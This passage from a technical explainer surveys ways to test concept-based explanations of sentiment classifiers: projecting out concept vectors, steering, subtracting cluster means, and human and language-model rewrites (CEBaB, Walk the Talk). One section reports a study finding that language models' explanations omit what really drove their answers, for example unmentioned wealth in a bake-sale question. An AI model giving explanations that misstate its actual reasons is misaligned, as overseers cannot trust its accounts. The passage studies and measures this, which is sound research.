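Projecting a concept out means removing the part of the activation that lies along the concept vector. If the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the concept vector is (0, 1), the result is (0.6, 0). The upper part of the classifier then computes the score from this result as usual.

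In the simplest case, the upper part computes the logit as ⟨w, a⟩ + b, and projecting the concept out changes the logit by −⟨a, c⟩⟨w, c⟩. Here ⟨a, c⟩ is how strongly the text matches the concept, and ⟨w, c⟩ is how heavily the classifier weights it. Inserting retrieved phrases makes the match strong in every review, so an insertion test mostly reflects the classifier's weighting. Removal reflects both the match and the weighting, so it has no effect on a review with no match.

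A missing concept doesn't always mean a match of zero. If reviews without blunt criticism still have an average match of 0.3 with that concept's vector, a match of exactly zero is unusual, and setting it to 0.3 would be better.

Removal can also miss concepts that the classifier uses. Suppose a review contains both blunt and indirect criticism, and either is enough for a negative prediction. If only one is removed, the prediction stays negative. A small effect can therefore mean that the classifier doesn't use the concept or that another concept is enough for the same prediction. Removing the two separately and then together distinguishes these cases.

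To test LACOAT, Yu and colleagues made a more drastic edit to RoBERTa. They took the single vector that represents the whole text in the last layer and subtracted the average activation of the cluster that LACOAT identified as most important for the prediction. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Predictions changed | Predictions changed by random vectors |
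|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 96.31% | 55.91% | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxic comments | 91.55% | 51.78% | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| Relation between two sentences | 87.69% | 82.08% | 8.83% | 0.55% |

The predictions clearly depend on what the researchers subtracted, but a cluster's average activation contains more than the concept. If a text's activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the cluster's average is (0.5, 0.8), subtracting the average leaves (0.1, 0), whereas projecting out the direction (0, 1) would leave (0.6, 0). The subtraction leaves so little of the activation that a classifier might give almost every text the same label. On an even mix of positive and negative reviews, that would change about half of an accurate classifier's predictions and reduce its accuracy to about 50%. The sentiment results are close to this, but the much smaller effect on the third task suggests that the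 subtraction doesn't always erase so much.

The random vectors are a weak control. RoBERTa's activations have 768 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/√768 ≈ 0.04 with any given direction. Subtracting a random vector therefore barely affects the directions the classifier uses. Subtracting the average of a different cluster with the same label would be a stricter control.

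The choice of edit and measure also affects the results. Li and colleagues compared two edits, removing a concept and adding a tiny amount of it. They measured the change in output in several ways, including the logit of the predicted class and the difference between whole probability distributions. For 200 neurons and sparse-autoencoder directions in Pythia-70M, a small language model, the average Kendall correlation between measures was about 0.5, which means that two measures ordered about 75% of concept pairs the same way on average. One measure, which combines the tiny addition with the change in training loss, was too inconsistent across subsets of the data to be reliable. These experiments used general text, not sentiment data, but they are a good reason to choose the edit and the measure before seeing any results.

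### Removing sentiment from language models

A classifier may represent general sentiment along one direction, with specific concepts such as blunt criticism lying close to it. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a sentiment direction in a range of models, with positive sentiment at one end and negative at the other. When they removed it while a model classified film review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, without any examples in the prompt, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. A loss of that size would reduce a model's accuracy from 90% to about 60% on an even mix of positive and negative sentences.

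Removing the direction only at commas accounted for 36 of those 76 percentage points. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model apparently uses commas to summarise the sentiment of the surrounding text. In an insertion test on a similar model, the punctuation between phrases might therefore affect how much each phrase influences the classifier's output.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) describes a related experiment on three language models. The researchers trained a separate linear classifier on unaltered activations for 2,000 sentences, then used it to read sentiment from edited activations. Removing a direction for positive and negative emotion lowered the classifier's accuracy on the Treebank's two-class version by 5 to 37 percentage points, while removing random directions of matched size lowered it by at most 0.88 points. If the classifier relies on the direction, its accuracy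 will fall even if the language model never uses the direction. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the models' decisions than that of Tigges and colleagues, and the paper claims only that removal degrades the classifier's readout.

A sentiment direction gives the experimenter another way to ask whether a concept matters for anything beyond its sentiment. If s is a unit vector for sentiment, the part of the concept vector c at right angles to it is

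$$c_\perp=c-\langle c,s\rangle\,s$$

The experimenter scales this remainder to length one and projects it out of the activations. If removing c changes the score but removing the remainder doesn't, the concept probably affects the classifier only by expressing praise or complaint. This test is the counterpart of inserting equally harsh phrases about another subject.

### Steering, and the route an insertion takes

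Steering, the reverse of removal, adds a multiple of the concept vector to the activations, a′ = a + αc, without changing the text. With the linear upper part above, the logit changes by α⟨w, c⟩ whatever the review contains. A rare concept can therefore have the same effect as a common one, which is also one of the main limitations of the insertion test. Steering has the advantage of moving the activations only along the concept vector, whereas inserted phrases contain other things as well. A large α can produce activations that no text would produce. A reasonable α is the average amount by which inserting the retrieved phrases raises the match with the concept.

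Combining insertion with removal shows how much of the shift depends on the concept vector. The experimenter inserts the phrases, then projects the concept out of the activations for the added windows before the upper part computes the score. Suppose the phrases lower the mean score from 0.52 to 0.30. If projecting out the concept brings the score back to 0.50, nearly all of the shift depended on the concept vector. If the score rises only to 0.31, something else in the phrases lowered it, and the concept is a poor explanation even though the insertion test gave a large shift.

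As a control, the experimenter projects random directions and the other concepts' vectors out of the same windows. In a transformer, the added words can also change the original words' activations, so the experimenter must also restore how strongly those activations matched the concept before the words were added.

### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

Any edit to the activations may produce values that no real text would. Rewriting the text avoids this if the new version is a review that someone might have written. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews in this way and used the results to test explanation methods.

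The collection started with 2,299 reviews from the booking website OpenTable. Each editor received a review and a goal, such as making the food sound bad, praising the service or removing any opinion of the noise, and was told to keep everything else the same. In a simplified example from the paper, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the overall rating falls from four stars to two. The finished collection has 15,089 texts. Five people judged whether each text expressed a positive opinion, a negative opinion or no opinion of the aspect in question, and five gave it an overall rating. The majority judgement matched the editor's goal for 99% of the edits.

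When two versions of a review differ in one aspect, the classifier's true response to the change is the difference between its outputs. The table gives the average change in stars for BERT, trained to predict the rating. The last two columns cover reviews that gave no opinion of the aspect before the change. Abraham and colleagues report those changes in the opposite direction, so the signs are reversed here.

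| Aspect | Negative to positive, human ratings | Negative to positive, BERT | Criticism added, BERT | Praise added, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 | −1.00 | +0.82 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 | −0.89 | +0.45 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 | −0.79 | +0.50 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 | −0.44 | +0.23 |

Abraham and colleagues consider BERT's responses well aligned with the human ratings. The aspects rank in the same order of influence for both, but service and ambiance affected BERT's predictions considerably more than they affected people's ratings. Adding criticism also changed BERT's prediction 1.2 to 2 times as much as adding praise did. Blunt criticism likewise changed the 2020 film-review classifier's prediction more than strong praise did. The human ratings in CEBaB show a similar imbalance for every aspect except noise, where the two changes are almost equal, so the imbalance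 isn't necessarily a fault in the classifier.

### How the explanation methods performed

Abraham and colleagues then asked whether explanation methods could predict these responses without access to the edited reviews. They measured each method's error in three ways. The L2 error is the straight-line distance between the predicted and true changes in class probabilities. The direction error is the cosine distance between them, which is 0 for changes in the same direction, 1 for changes at right angles and 2 for opposite changes. The size error compares only the sizes of the changes. The table gives the results for BERT with five classes, and lower values are better.

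| Method | How it estimates the effect of a change | L2 error | Direction error | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Takes the difference between two random predictions | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Similar review | Finds a real review that matches the edited version's aspects | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Predicts the classifier's output from the four aspects | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with each value | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
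| INLP | Repeatedly projects out directions that predict the aspect | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Trains a second model without information about the aspect | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Measures the effect of a tiny step along a concept vector | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides the prediction among concept vectors | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

Abraham and colleagues intended the similar-review method as a simple baseline, but it was the best at predicting the size of a change and close to the best at predicting its direction. Only S-Learner and INLP matched or beat it on any of the main measures. The researchers describe this as a starkly negative result for methods that are supposed to explain a model.

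ConceptSHAP did worse than random guesses on the first two measures, but this is not a straightforward test of the 2020 method. Abraham and colleagues gave it concept vectors trained on the labelled aspects instead of vectors it had discovered, and had it divide up class probabilities instead of accuracy. It also had no information about whether an aspect would become better or worse. If a method gives the same answer for a change and its reverse, the two cosine distances are 1 − cos θ and 1 + cos θ, which average 1 however good the answer is. This may explain much of TCAV's result and part of ConceptSHAP's. The results also varied by classifier. For GPT-2 with two classes, ConceptSHAP's L2 error was 0.39, well below the random method's 0.59.

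The completeness figures are more damaging. The four concept vectors had a combined completeness above 0.9 for every model, close to the 0.97 that Yeh and colleagues report for film reviews. A set of concepts can therefore recover most of a classifier's accuracy even when the method built on it poorly predicts what happens when one concept changes.

Human edits have weaknesses too. In one published pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" becomes "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", and the collection records this as a change from negative ambiance to no opinion of the ambiance. The rating rises from one star to five because the edit reversed the whole review. In the 176 cases where two people edited the same review with the same goal, the resulting ratings usually differed by no more than one star, but one star is still large compared with an average effect of half a star. Human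 editing, like the double rewrite, also requires naming a discovered vector before testing it.

An experimenter could use CEBaB to check the insertion test. They could take reviews that don't mention the food, append phrases retrieved for bad food, and compare the change in rating with the change produced by people's edits to the same reviews. If the appended phrases lowered the rating by three stars on average and the edits lowered it by one, the insertion test would be exaggerating the effect of an ordinary complaint.

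### Edits by a language model

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o, to do the editing. They were testing whether language models' explanations of their answers mention what really influenced those answers. GPT-4o listed the concepts in a question, such as the ages of two job candidates, and wrote new versions with one concept removed or given a different value. The model under test answered each version 50 times. The researchers measured a concept's effect by how much the distribution of answers changed. Because 50 answers give a noisy estimate, they used a statistical model that pools information from related concepts. They then counted how often the explanations indicated that the concept had influenced the answer. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and these counts.

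On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The 90% intervals are wide (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the order of the models is doubtful. On 30 medical questions, the scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.34 for GPT-4o.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which of them is incompetent. The men's wealth had the largest effect on GPT-4o's answers, at 0.64, but its explanations never mentioned wealth. They always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of only 0.03.

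Removing the men's wealth and swapping it had different effects on the answers to this question. Before the edits, all three models almost always answered that nobody could tell. When the editor removed the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who was asking for help, which suggests that mentioning wealth had made them more cautious. When the editor swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one. Experimenters should therefore report removals and replacements separately. Replacing harsh criticism with praise, for instance, will usually change a sentiment score more than deleting the criticism, because the praise adds a concept of its own.

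For film reviews, the experimenter would select reviews that strongly match a concept such as blunt criticism and ask a language model to remove the criticism while keeping the rest. The edited reviews should match the concept vector less strongly and match other concepts about as much as before. People should also check a sample of the edits, since Matton and colleagues found occasional errors in GPT-4o's. They also note that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. For example, a review that calls a film the worst of the year may also give it one star, so the classifier can still get the same information from the rating after the insult is removed. The double rewrite can help with other side effects, such as corrected spelling.

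### Comparing the interventions with an insertion test

The last column of the table covers the most common disagreement, in which inserting the phrases produces a large control-adjusted shift but the other intervention has little effect.

| Intervention | What changes | What stays fixed | How natural the input is | What a positive result means | If insertion has a large effect and this doesn't |
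|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a concept score to zero | One score in a surrogate | The text and the other scores | Real text, but possibly unusual rebuilt activations | The surrogate's predictions depend on the score | The concept is rare, another concept duplicates it, or the surrogate is inaccurate |
| Projecting out a concept vector | Activations along one direction | The text and all other directions | Real text, but possibly unusual activations | The classifier uses that direction on ordinary text | The concept is rare or duplicated, or the phrases work through other content |
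| Subtracting a cluster's average | Activations along many directions | The text | Real text, but often very unusual activations | The prediction depends on something in the average | The phrases probably work through content outside the cluster |
| Steering | Activations along one direction, by a chosen amount | The text and all other directions | Real text, but unusual activations if the amount is large | Moving along the direction is enough to change the score | The added amount is too small, or the phrases work through other content |
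| Rewriting by people | The wording for one named concept | The rest of the review, if the editor succeeds | Close to ordinary text | The classifier responds to the concept in context | The concept has little effect in context, the name is wrong, or five fragments are an unrealistic dose |
| Rewriting by a language model | The wording for one named concept | The rest of the review, apart from side effects | Fluent, but in the language model's style | The classifier responds to the concept or to a side effect of the edit | As with human edits, or the language model left part of the concept in place |
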